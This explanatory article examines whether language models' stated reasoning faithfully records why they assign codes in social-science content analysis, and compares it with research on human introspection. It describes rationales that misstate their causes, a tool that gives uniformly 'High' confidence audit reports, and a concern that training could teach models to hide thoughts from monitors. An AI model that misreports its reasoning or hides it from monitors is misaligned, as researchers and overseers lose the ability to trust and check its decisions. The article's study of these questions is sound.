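# Chain-of-thought as a record of how a language model codes text

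## What do coding, chain of thought and faithfulness mean?

In the social sciences, coding means assigning categories to pieces of text according to written rules, not programming a computer. A word search can't show how often newspapers portray someone as an activist, or which problems patients raise in interviews, so people read the passages one by one and mark each with the categories that apply. Each category is a code, and the marks become data that the researcher can count, compare or put into a regression.

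This is slow work, and researchers now give much of it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model can also write out reasons for every decision, which human coders rarely do. Some researchers treat that text as documentation of how the model reached its decisions. Judging whether they are right to do so requires terms from both content analysis and machine learning.

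### How a coding study runs

In deductive coding, researchers choose the categories before they start, usually from theory, whereas in inductive coding they develop them as they read. *LLM-Assisted Content Analysis* (Chew, Bollenbacher and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual sequence for a deductive study.

Coding begins with a codebook, a document that defines each code and the conditions for applying it, often with examples. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) reproduces a codebook entry from educational research that scores how specific a student's weekly study goal is. "Prepare for the tutorial" scores 0. A goal to read "all the materials" for the Friday tutorial scores 1, because it still contains some vague terms. A goal to read all five articles assigned for that tutorial scores 2.

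Two people then code the same sample independently, and the team measures how often they agree. *Practical Strategies for Health Equity Researchers to Enhance Analytic Rigor* gives 10 to 25 percent of the data as common practice, and *Coding linguistic elements in clinical interactions* recommends a random subset of at least 10 percent. Low agreement often points to a fault in the codebook, such as a vague definition or overlapping codes, though the coders may also need more training.

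Next the coders review the passages they coded differently and settle on one code for each. These decisions can serve as a gold standard, the set of human decisions against which researchers score any other coder. Dunivin (2025), in *Scaling hermeneutics*, built a gold standard of 111 newspaper passages this way, for a study with a code named "Activist". Fang and colleagues warn that even a careful gold standard may contain errors.

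Once agreement is high enough, the coders divide up the remaining material or one of them codes it all. The interview study *Modeling immersion pathways in XR-based cultural heritage IP narrative experiences* is an example of this at a common scale. Two coders independently coded 5 of 16 transcripts, discussed every disagreement, clarified the codebook where its categories overlapped, and then coded the rest.

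Researchers mostly use a language model at this last stage. They put the codebook into the prompt, the instructions that the model receives along with each passage. In Chew and colleagues' procedure, the model first helps test the draft codebook. Then the model and at least one person code the same small sample, and if they agree well enough, the model codes the rest.

### Cohen's kappa

The obvious measure of agreement is the share of passages that two coders gave the same code. Chance agreement inflates this share whenever one code is much more common than the other. Kirilenko and Stepchenkova (2016), in *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification*, imagine two coders who ignore the text and randomly assign 10 percent of the items to one category and 90 percent to the other. They would agree on 82 percent of the items (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90).

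Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Its formula is

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each coder uses each code. Suppose coders A and B decide whether the code "Activist" applies to each of 100 passages:

| | B: yes | B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: yes | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| A: no | 5 | 65 | 70 |
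| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

A and B agree on 20 + 65 = 85 of the 100 passages, so observed agreement is 0.85. Chance agreement depends only on how often each coder says yes, which is 30 percent of the time for A and 25 percent for B. Two coders answering at random at those rates would both say yes to 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075 of the passages and both say no to 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525, so chance agreement is 0.075 + 0.525 = 0.60. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which is (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.25 / 0.40 = 0.625.

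A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Many researchers use Landis and Koch's scale, on which 0.61 to 0.80 counts as "substantial", so A and B would just qualify. These cut-offs are arbitrary, as *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, an orthopaedic study that uses them, notes. Fang and colleagues advise researchers to set a target before they begin, based on what the later analysis needs.

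Researchers also compute kappa between a model and the gold standard. In both uses, kappa depends only on the final codes, so it would be the same even if A and B marked a passage "Activist" for entirely different reasons.

### How a model produces a code and a reason

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Fang and colleagues explain the step as a very large relative of logistic regression. From all the text so far, the model computes a long list of numbers, $\mathbf{h}$, that represents patterns in that text. Every token in the vocabulary has its own list of learned weights; call the list for token number $i$ $\mathbf{w}_i$. The model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives the token a score, $s_i = \mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{h}$. It then turns the scores into probabilities, with the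 sum running over the whole vocabulary:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

The software picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, and adds it to the text. The model then computes $\mathbf{h}$ again from the longer text, and the two steps repeat until the answer ends.

Whatever the model has already written is part of the input to what it writes next. If a prompt asks for a reason and then a code, the model generates the code from the codebook, the passage and its own reason. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, write this as two draws from a model $M$. The model draws the reasoning $c$ from $M(\cdot \mid x)$, where $x$ is the input text, and then draws the answer $y$ from $M(\cdot \mid x, c)$. If the prompt asks for the code first, the model draws $y$ from $M(\cdot \mid x)$ and then the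 reason from $M(\cdot \mid x, y)$. A reason can therefore affect the code only if the model writes the reason first.

When a model writes a reason before its code, the reason can affect the code, but the model might have chosen the same code without it. An experiment is needed to find out whether it would have.

### Four kinds of stated reasoning

Researchers use "chain of thought", "rationale", "explanation" and "reasoning" loosely, and the words can refer to four different texts. "Stated reasoning" is a convenient name for all four texts.

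A rationale before the code is the reasons that a prompt asks a model to give before it decides on a code. Asking for one is a form of chain-of-thought prompting, since a chain of thought is any reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Dunivin used such a prompt, with a justification step followed by a decision step.

An explanation written after the code may look exactly like a rationale written before it. Which one the model produces can depend on the order of the output fields. Fang and colleagues have the model fill in two fields for each student, a score and then the reasoning "to justify the score". Because the score comes first, the reasoning explains a score the model has already given. Swapping the fields would make it a rationale before the code.

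A reasoning model is a model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers, whether or not the prompt asks for one. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Reasoning models* says the length can range from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands. The model may restate the task, try one approach, check it and drop it for another. This text is ordinary output and does not include the numbers in $\mathbf{h}$ or the weights that act on them. The software developer Armin Ronacher describes it as text that the model is trained to put in a scratchpad before its final answer.

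A reasoning summary is a provider's shortened version of a chain of thought, shown in place of the original. For models that companies host themselves, it is often all a researcher can get. OpenAI and Anthropic (*Thinking*) both state that they do not release the raw text, and Google (*Gemini thinking*) offers "thought summaries" that users have to switch on. At Anthropic, a different model writes the summary and the model that does the coding never receives it, so the summary cannot have influenced the answer, even though it may appear above it on the screen.

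One request can produce all of these texts, although a rationale normally comes either before or after the code, not both. Suppose a researcher gives a reasoning model the two-field format of Fang and colleagues. The model first writes a chain of thought, which may shape the score. It then writes the score and then the explanation, which can't shape the score but can draw on the chain of thought. The provider may add a summary. A researcher who saves "the reasoning" from such a run has to know which of these texts is in the file.

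### Faithful, plausible and complete

Two terms for judging stated reasoning, "faithful" and "plausible", come from work on explaining machine-learning models in general. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often conflate them. Stated reasoning is faithful if it accurately reflects what produced the decision. It is plausible if it convinces a reader, whether or not it is faithful. To show why the distinction matters, they describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may leave the judge worse off than no explanation.

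However carefully a person checks a rationale, they can compare it with the passage and the codebook, but neither shows how the model reached its decision. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg hold that human judgements of an explanation's quality measure plausibility and should play no part in a test of faithfulness.

Stated reasoning is complete if it includes every factor that affected the decision. Researchers differ on whether reasoning must be complete to be faithful. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make completeness one of the conditions of faithfulness. In their sense, a faithful explanation has to identify all the causally important factors, but it doesn't have to record every internal computation. Zaman and Srivastava treat completeness and faithfulness as separate properties. They argue that a short text will leave things out because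 it has to compress a computation spread over a very large network, and that an omission alone doesn't show that what remains is wrong.

An invented case makes the differences easier to see. Take a codebook with this entry: "Activist: apply when the passage describes the person taking part in organised political or social action. A reputation for strong opinions is not enough." And take this passage:

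> Joan Pruitt, a retired bus driver who belongs to the Mill Lane tenants' association, has spent the spring collecting signatures against the closure of the local library. The outspoken 71-year-old wants 2,000 names by June.

A model codes the passage "Activist". In a real study nobody would know exactly why, but here the causes can be stipulated. Two things produced the decision: the signature collecting and the word "outspoken". Had either been missing, the model would not have applied the code. Nothing else about Pruitt made any difference, including her age, her old job and the tenants' association. Here are four rationales that the model might have given:

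| Rationale | Faithful | Plausible | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The passage calls her outspoken." | yes | no | no |
| "She belongs to a tenants' association, which organises residents to press for change." | no | yes | no |
| "Her age decided it. The signatures and the word 'outspoken' merely confirmed it." | no | no | yes |
| "She is collecting signatures against a library closure, which is organised political action." | yes | yes | no |

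The rationale about the word "outspoken" gives a true but incomplete account of the decision, and it will not persuade anyone who knows the codebook, which rules out reputation as a ground for coding. A reviewer would probably accept the rationale about the tenants' association without comment, because it cites the passage correctly and connects it to the definition. But it is wrong about the model, which would have chosen the same code if Pruitt had not belonged to any group. The rationale about her age is complete, since it mentions both real causes, but it presents her age as the main cause when her age had no effect on the decision.

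The rationale about the signatures is harder to classify. Everything in it is accurate and fits the codebook, but it leaves out that the model relied on a word the codebook told it to disregard. Barez and colleagues would call it unfaithful for that reason. As Zaman and Srivastava use the term, it can be faithful but incomplete. Their distinction seems more useful for coding, because unfaithful and incomplete rationales mislead a researcher in different ways. A researcher can't trust any of the tenants' association rationale, but can trust the claims in the signatures rationale and would go wrong only in concluding that nothing else mattered.

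A code can be correct whether or not its rationale is faithful. Collecting signatures against a closure is organised political action, so "Activist" is the right code for Pruitt, and the decision would be scored as correct against the gold standard whichever rationale came with it. A wrong code can also have a faithful rationale, which would show the mistake that led to it.

The yes and no entries in the table are a simplification. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation of a complicated model will be completely faithful, because any explanation is an approximation and loses information. They propose asking how faithful an explanation is, for which tasks and on which inputs. A model's rationales might be faithful enough to rely on for "Activist" but not for a code that depends on recognising irony, or for short news items but not for long interviews.

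## What record do models and human coders leave of their decisions?

Coding Dunivin's 232 newspaper passages on all nine of the study's codes takes 2,088 decisions. If a coder spent one minute writing down the reason for each, that would add almost 35 hours of work, and a second coder would need the same again. A language model writes its reasons in the same response as its codes, which takes little extra time, and anyone with the file can search them. The best argument for treating model reasons as documentation is that a study can have a written reason for every decision.

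### The claim and who makes it

Much of the support comes from researchers who build or test tools for model coding. Kim and Mitchell (2026), in *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus*, reviewed 118 papers on automated coding and found that users want to know why a tool assigned each code. One of their four design goals is for the tool to state a reason for every code. Than, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Updating “The Future of Coding”*, had models justify their classifications of magazine articles in a sentence, and suggest using these sentences to assess which words may have influenced the decision.

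*Affording Process Auditability with QualAnalyzer* (Lu, Rodriguez-Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that sends passages to a model one at a time and saves each prompt, passage and response in a spreadsheet. In one test, OpenAI's GPT 5.2 scored student essays and justified each score with quotations. Lu and colleagues write that a reviewer of the spreadsheet can inspect both the score and "the reasoning that produced it".

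Jeldtoft and Yousef (2026), in *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis*, compared a model's reasons for its codes with those of human coders. A small model, Mistral 7B, and three researchers each inductively coded the same five segments from Danish interviews about family life between the 1950s and 1970s, and justified their codes. Two other researchers then rated the justifications for clarity and adequacy on a five-point scale, without knowing who had written which. The model averaged 3.80 and the researchers 2.73. Ratings of how well the codes captured the segments were much closer (3.40 for the model and 3.13 for the researchers), so the model's advantage was mostly in explaining its codes.

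Five segments are too few to show how models and people compare in general, and Jeldtoft and Yousef call their results indicative. The raters also judged how good each justification looked to a reader. This is plausibility in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, so even a much larger study of this kind would not show whether the justifications were faithful. Jeldtoft and Yousef don't claim that they were. They say auditability comes from the whole workflow, which links every code to its segment and its justification, "rather than from the transparency of the language model itself".

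Any complete saved file documents what the model received and what it returned. It documents why the model chose the code only if the stated reason is faithful, and saving a reason doesn't make it faithful. The phrase "the reasoning that produced it" implies that the reason is faithful. The model in that test returned a score and a justification, and if it wrote the score first, the justification can't have produced the score.

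Chew and colleagues (2023) were more careful. They also asked their model for reasons, but treated them "primarily as an aid for human reviewers" checking individual decisions. They warned against reading too much into the reasons, because it was not well understood how far they reflect the way a model decides. Tai and Li (2026) take a similar position in *When F1 Is Not Enough*. To trace a coding error to its source, they compare the passage, the codebook entry, the human code and the model's code, and use the model's rationale only as supplementary information.

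### What a human team leaves

A human team usually leaves its codes, its codebook and a measure of how well the coders agreed. Some teams also keep memos, or notes from the meetings where they settled disagreements. These records seldom include the reason for an individual code, even when the decision took judgement. *Achieving transparency traceability and readability with human coded data* gives the example of counting the journalists a government has imprisoned, where coders have to decide which sources to believe even though the count seems factual.

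Figures on how often published studies include coders' reasons are hard to find, and the nearest evidence concerns reporting in general. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) examines 591 papers that introduced text datasets, 314 of which reported that people had labelled or checked the data. It rates quality management as subpar in 30 percent of the papers annotated for the study, and finds a general lack of proper reporting on who did the labelling and how. Its list of 22 methods for managing quality includes pilot studies and debriefing the annotators, but not recording the reason behind a label. Projects that had to reconcile conflicting labels mostly did so by majority vote, which doesn't require anyone to give a reason. Most of these datasets were made for machine learning, where habits may differ from those in content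 analysis, but articles in political science and psychology often leave out similar details.

Human coders also rely on unwritten instructions. Chew and colleagues point out that researchers often clarify definitions with one another while they develop or apply a codebook, and these informal decisions don't always reach the final version.

Tai and Li describe a codebook that sorts statements about European Council summits into credit-claiming, credit-sharing, blame-shifting and descriptive ones. After several rounds of training and revision, the original team reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 (an agreement measure on the same scale as kappa). Independent coders who applied the released codebook reached only about 0.43. Differences in the coders' experience could explain some of this gap, but Tai and Li think it suggests that the original team used conventions that an outsider can't recover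 from the text. That seems likely given how much training the team had.

Lu and colleagues had the same problem when they wanted a model to code interviews about data curation with another researcher's published codebook. The codebook listed the codes without full definitions, so they had to look for the definitions in the dissertation behind the codebook. They used only the codes that the dissertation explained clearly enough.

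### The two records side by side

| Part of the record | Human team | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The codebook, usually without the training and discussion that filled its gaps | The full prompt, including the codebook |
| Coder | Sometimes a description such as "two research assistants" | Model name, version and settings |
| Codes | Final codes, sometimes also each coder's original ones | Codes from every run |
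| Reason for each code | Rarely | Yes, if the prompt asks for one |
| Disagreements | An agreement figure, sometimes notes on how the team settled them | Differences between runs or models, and a transcript if models debate them |
| What the coder learned earlier | Education and experience, mostly unrecorded | Training data, mostly undisclosed |
| Repeating the work | New coders can apply the codebook, perhaps with lower agreement | Anyone can rerun the prompt while the same version is available |

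The model's clearest advantage is that the prompt contains everything the researcher told it, and no meeting changed how it treats borderline cases. This is true whether or not the model's reasons are faithful. It also means that a model working from a published codebook, like the independent coders in the summit study, lacks the original team's training.

The right-hand column lists what a study can save, but many studies save much less. If a researcher uploads all the interviews to a chatbot and asks for the main themes, the answer may not indicate which passages it is based on. Lu and colleagues rate the auditability of that approach as low, human coding as moderate, and coding passage by passage with saved prompts and outputs as high. They based these ratings on argument rather than measurement. The high rating reflects how much a reader can inspect, not whether the reasons are faithful.

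Disagreements are harder to compare. Dunivin considers the loss of discussion between coders a real drawback of using a model, because people who argue over an ambiguous passage can reconcile their readings and code it better. Kim and Mitchell tried to supply something similar by having two model coders independently label data from education, law, sociology and medicine, justify their codes and debate the conflicts. They published the discussions, so other researchers can read how the models argued over a passage. The models acknowledged each other's views and proposed alternatives much as people do, but fell short of human coders in asking questions to clear up uncertainty and in drawing on personal experience.

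### What is missing from the model's record

Model providers disclose little about their training data. A researcher can't find out what a model learned about activists before it read the codebook entry for "Activist", or how much that affected the code it assigned. A human coder's equivalent is a lifetime of reading the news, which no study documents either, but a reader can at least ask the coder about their background.

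The record also lacks the raw chain of thought, which OpenAI and Anthropic currently withhold. These policies can change quickly. In June 2025, *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, a post from the Social Science Research Council, described Anthropic as showing the full reasoning, OpenAI as showing a summary, and DeepSeek as showing everything its R1 model wrote. A team that saved full reasoning from Anthropic under the policy the post described couldn't collect the same kind of record today.

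The post gives two motives for OpenAI's policy. OpenAI feared that publishing the text would create an incentive to moderate it during training, which could teach the model to stop writing down objectionable thoughts. It also wanted to prevent competitors from training cheaper models on the text. The concern about moderation is a serious argument against demanding publication, since a chain of thought cleaned up for the public might be a worse record than one that only the company can read. But the policy also prevents outsiders from checking the summary against the original in a coding study.

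The policies don't affect rationales, which researchers receive in full, so a study can still record a reason for every decision. But a hosted reasoning model may choose a code in its chain of thought before it starts the rationale, and the researcher then can't read the text in which the model weighed one code against another.

The record may also be impossible to reproduce. A provider can withdraw a hosted model or update it without notice, and after an update the same prompt may give different codes and reasons. Even an unchanged model can vary from run to run when the software picks tokens at random. Lu and colleagues had GPT 5.2 code 23 interview transcripts twice for each of three topics. The two runs agreed perfectly on whether a topic was present, and their counts of mentions differed by one in three or four transcripts per topic. That is more consistent than most pairs of people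 would be. But the comparison covers only the codes and counts. Two runs can assign the same code for different stated reasons, so a file with one rationale per passage may omit other reasons that the model might have given.

Open-weight models avoid some of these problems. Their developers publish the learned weights, so a research team can run a model on its own computers and keep the exact version indefinitely. If the model writes a chain of thought, the team can read all of it, because no provider can withhold any of the output. Jeldtoft and Yousef chose Mistral 7B partly because it let them keep sensitive interviews under the university's control. They also configured it deterministically, which reduces variation between runs. One drawback is that related Mistral models perform worse in Danish than larger proprietary models. Developers of open-weight models also don't usually release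 the training data. Researchers can study the computation inside an open-weight model, which they can't do with a hosted service, but even a complete chain of thought isn't necessarily faithful.

### Studying the reasoning as text

*From Bias to Social Epistemology*, a paper for the 2026 meeting of the American Sociological Association, proposes treating a model's reasoning as data in its own right, "without claiming access to model internals". This approach avoids the question of faithfulness by studying how models explain things: which categories they use, which mechanisms they invoke and in what order they put causes.

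The paper uses data from 1972 to 2022 from the General Social Survey, a survey of American adults. The researchers prompted GPT and Gemini to answer survey items as a particular kind of respondent and to write out the reasoning behind each answer. They then compared the vocabulary and embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) of the reasoning texts. The reasoning for a persona with several social characteristics often differed from the sum of the reasoning for each characteristic alone. The researchers describe this pattern as consistent with intersectional explanation, the idea in sociology that characteristics such as race and gender work in combination.

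This is a sound use of the texts because the conclusions are about the texts. If a model regularly explains poor respondents' answers by their upbringing and rich respondents' answers by their interests, that is a finding about how the model writes, even if neither explanation had any effect on the answers. But the finding couldn't document a coding decision. A researcher who wants to know why a passage about Joan Pruitt received the code "Activist" needs to know what caused the decision, which a description of the model's usual style of explanation doesn't identify.

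### More text, more to check

Recording a model's reasons as well as its codes produces many more statements, any of which can be wrong. Jeldtoft and Yousef print a sample of their model's work in which a woman recalls a pay rise at her brewery job and says she had a good life, "a wonderful life". The model assigned the code "positive life experience", which seems right, and justified it by her "having a good life and a happy family". The printed passage mentions her husband, an apartment and the possibility that questions about children will come next, but nothing about a happy family.

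Anyone who compares that justification with the passage can find the mistake, which is a benefit of recording reasons, but Lu and colleagues warn that a study can produce a complete audit trail without any researcher reading the model's justifications. Their interview study also shows that a well-kept record can leave a disagreement between coders unresolved. In both runs the model counted 43 or 44 mentions of ethics review boards, while the original study counted 33, even though it had coded more transcripts. The saved quotations would let someone check whether the model overcounted or the original coder missed some, but Lu and colleagues don't settle which.

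A record's format can make it look more reliable than it is. Baidwan (2026), in *Auditing GenAI reasoning in qualitative analysis*, gave twelve prompts to NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions about documents a user uploads, and logged 20 analytic decisions on eight interview transcripts. The tool produced its codes first and retrieved the supporting excerpts afterwards, so it may have looked up the quotation beside a code after making the decision. When Baidwan asked for an overview of what it had covered, the result resembled a formal audit report, but every confidence rating was "High" and there were no stable references for checking the claims. This was a small student project on one tool, and the order in which the codes and excerpts appeared doesn't show what happened inside the model.

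Searching the file may not help either. Suppose a researcher suspects that the word "outspoken" is influencing the code "Activist", and searches all the rationales for that word. If the rationale for Pruitt's code had mentioned only the signatures she collected, the search would miss her, even though "outspoken" was one of the two causes of the decision.

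## Do human coders know why they chose a code?

A human coder could leave the same gap, mentioning only Pruitt's signatures and not knowing that the word "outspoken" had any effect. Few coders record their reasons, mainly because of the effort (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, *Through the Judge's Eyes*, 2025), so direct evidence of those reasons is scarce. But psychologists have long studied how well people can explain their own judgements, sometimes using tasks close to coding.

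### Reasons drawn from shared theories

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) makes the best-known sceptical case, arguing that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. In one experiment, 52 passers-by compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, yet nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

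People can also cite things that made no difference. In another experiment, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version that left out the description of the baby's messy crib. Cutting the description had no detectable effect on how moving the students found the scene, but 86 percent of those who read the description said it had increased the scene's impact. If these were a model's rationales, the answers about the stockings would be incomplete and the answers about the crib would be unfaithful.

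Nisbett and Wilson think such reasons come from a culture's shared theories about what usually causes what. In their view, when people are asked why they liked something, they report the causes they judge plausible. Their article describes an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows that tested this idea on judgements about a text. Women read a long application for a job as a counsellor in a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details, including whether the applicant had excellent academic credentials and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers judged the applicant on four qualities and then said how much each detail had influenced each judgement. The researchers measured each detail's actual effect by comparing readers who saw it with readers who didn't. Outsiders who never saw the application guessed what effect such details would have.

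| Judgement | Correlation of readers' reports with actual effects | Correlation of readers' reports with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The readers knew what had affected their judgement of intelligence, but the outsiders' guesses were just as accurate (0.98). For the other judgements, the readers' reports had little to do with the actual effects but still resembled the outsiders' guesses. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were consulting the same theories.

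These numbers call for caution because each correlation rests on only five details, and a later reanalysis of the experiment found evidence that the readers did have some access to their reasons. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively, and that their participants may have been responding to what the experiment seemed to demand. Nisbett and Wilson concede that some people may have denied the position effect to avoid looking foolish. The match with outsiders is also weaker evidence than it looks, because two people can reach the same correct answer in different ways.

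The result on intelligence is probably the most relevant to coding. Nisbett and Wilson think the readers were accurate because their culture has fairly clear rules about what counts as a sign of intelligence. They expect people to report accurately wherever they have learned such rules. Clinical psychologists and stockbrokers, for example, could describe with at least some accuracy how they weighed different kinds of evidence. A codebook states its rules explicitly, so in a clear case like Pruitt's, a trained coder who gives the signatures as the reason for coding her as an activist is probably right. But anyone with the codebook could have given the same reason without having coded the passage.

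A coder's account is likely to be least accurate about influences that the codebook doesn't mention. Nisbett and Wilson expect people to be particularly unaware of the effects of order and contrast, and a coder who works through 232 passages in a row is exposed to both. A woman collecting signatures might look less like an activist after ten passages about hunger strikers, but few coders would mention those earlier passages when explaining their choice.

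### Reports made during the task

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that the accuracy of a report depends on how and when a researcher asks for it. They argued that short-term memory holds a small amount of information, whatever a person is currently attending to, and that new information soon overwrites it. People can report what is in short-term memory, but they may have to infer an answer if a researcher asks about something that was never there or has since disappeared.

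This gives fairly strict conditions for an accurate report. The person must have attended to the information, and must report it while doing the task or immediately afterwards. The question should ask what went through the person's mind on that occasion, because people may answer "How do you usually do this?" with a theory, and "Did you use the definition?" is a leading question. Ericsson and Simon found that the studies in Nisbett and Wilson's review often broke these conditions, for instance by asking too late or by asking people to explain why they differed from a group they had never seen. Their account also fits the stocking result, since people who never attended to the stockings' position would have no memory of it to report.

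When the conditions were better, people's reports closely matched their behaviour. The task most like coding was card sorting. In one experiment, people sorted illustrated cards and stated the rule they were following. A later analysis found that they put the card where they said they would in all but 11 of 34,408 trials. In another experiment, people gave a reason for each placement, and the reason fitted the placement in all but 2 of 1,962 trials. This second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a reason can fit a decision without having caused it. The first result is stronger evidence if people stated the rule before they placed the card.

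The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since both expect people to leave out influences they never noticed. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker, who held that a think-aloud record is fairly reliable for what it contains but not for what it omits. Zaman and Srivastava draw a similar distinction for models, whose reasoning can be faithful without being complete.

With practice, the steps of a task become automatic and no longer pass through short-term memory, so people have less to report. A new coder may check each passage against the definition of "activist" clause by clause, but after several hundred passages may recognise an activist at a glance. The experienced coders whose decisions a team trusts most may then be the least able to say how they made them.

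These conditions correspond only partly to the order of a model's output, with a rationale before the code as thinking aloud and an explanation after it as hindsight. Ericsson and Simon separate thinking aloud from explaining. People who think aloud voice what is already in mind, while people who have to explain must look for reasons and connections they might not otherwise have considered, which can change how they do the task. A model that is told to justify a code before choosing it has to explain, even though the timing resembles thinking aloud. The conditions also come from a theory of human memory, which does not imply that a model's text is accurate because it came first.

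### Defending a choice one did not make

Later experiments asked people to explain choices they had never made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On 3 of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants spotted the swap at the time in 46 of 354 trials, or 13 percent. Even counting every later sign that they had noticed, they appeared to detect no more than 26 percent of the swaps.

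Raters who didn't know which explanations were for swapped choices and which were for real ones found them equally detailed, emotional and confident. Some participants praised a feature that only the rejected face had, which can't have been the reason for their choice. Others described the face they had originally picked. Johansson and colleagues call the effect choice blindness.

The effect also appears with other materials. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) secretly swapped jams and teas, and shoppers detected at most a third of the swaps. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2014) used a task closer to coding, in which 88 people rated on a ten-point scale how sympathetic faces looked. They later saw some of their ratings altered by three points and missed almost 41 percent of these changes. But when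 they learned that some ratings were false and tried to recall their own, they adopted the false rating in only 3 percent of trials.

People can notice a swap without objecting to it, however. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran two computer versions of the experiment with 64 people, measured their pupils, and asked them afterwards to pick out the swapped pairs. Pupils widened after swaps even when participants said nothing. Grassi and colleagues estimate that participants had noticed 65.5 percent of the swaps they didn't report. Some thought they had pressed the wrong key, and others assumed the swaps were part of the experiment.

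That average combines very different results for different pictures. Participants later identified 83 percent of the unreported swaps when the pictures were colour photographs of varied subjects, but only 29 percent when they were black-and-white faces, as in several earlier studies. Recognising a swap afterwards doesn't prove that someone noticed it at the time, and people may behave differently when someone performs a card trick in front of them. Still, the study makes it doubtful that three quarters of the original swaps went unnoticed.

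It does much less to restore confidence in the explanations. In the experiment with colour photographs, ten people never objected during the task. Eight of them said afterwards that they had given reasons for the picture they were shown instead of the one they had chosen, even though they had noticed swaps. A transcript of those reasons would mislead a reader just as much as if they had noticed nothing.

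A coding team does something similar when it meets to settle disagreements. A coder sees a code beside a passage, perhaps weeks after assigning it, and has to explain why they chose it. If someone had entered the wrong code in the spreadsheet, the coder might defend it. The risk is probably smaller than with faces or jam because the coder can reread the passage and check it against the code's definition, but the reason they give would then describe the second reading rather than the first.

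### Thinking aloud at scale

Having coders think aloud would avoid the delay, but transcribing and analysing speech takes so long that traditional studies had only one or a few participants. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used language models for most of this work. They asked 640 people to think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Each person had up to three minutes for each of ten problems, and the software prompted anyone who went quiet.

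A speech-recognition model transcribed the recordings. A language model then coded each transcript as a graph of the player's search, with a point for every set of available numbers and a line for every operation the player tried. Two of the researchers coded 50 transcripts by hand for comparison. The best models agreed with these two researchers slightly less than the researchers agreed with each other. Hand-coding all 4,947 usable transcripts would have taken about 816 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model whose graphs the researchers used, took less than two hours and cost $74.

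The study compared these players with 60 others who were not asked to think aloud, to see whether talking changed the task. On the same problems, the players who thought aloud solved 49 percent and the others solved 53 percent, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Thinking aloud also slowed people down, from 118 seconds per problem to 125. But the same problems were hard for both groups, so the researchers found no evidence that talking changed how people reasoned.

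This is evidence that asking for the report doesn't greatly disturb the process, which is one part of validity, but it doesn't show that the reports were accurate or complete. The researchers discarded 1,240 of 6,400 recordings for containing nothing relevant to the task, and they acknowledge that people may not say everything they consider. The game also suits the method unusually well because a player has to keep each intermediate result in mind to use it in the next step, while deciding whether a passage describes an activist may have no such steps.

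### One standard or two?

If people know so little about their own reasons, it may seem unfair to demand faithful reasons from a model. Zerilli and colleagues (2019) argue more generally in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent people are. People justify their actions by citing beliefs and aims, and aren't expected to explain what their neurons did. Zerilli and colleagues think justifications of algorithmic decisions should take a similar form. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) defend a double standard in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, arguing that some situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. They apply this argument to automated transport, among other areas.

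A researcher can question a model about its reasons just as they can question a human coder, and either answer may be a fresh inference. The most useful question would be whether the coder would still have chosen "Activist" without the word "outspoken", but Ericsson and Simon hold that nobody can answer that kind of hypothetical from memory. With a model, the researcher can delete the word and run the passage again. A person remembers the first version, so experiments like the one with the job application compare groups of readers and find average effects. It is reasonable to ask for more evidence about a model's reasons than about a person's, because that evidence is so much easier to get.

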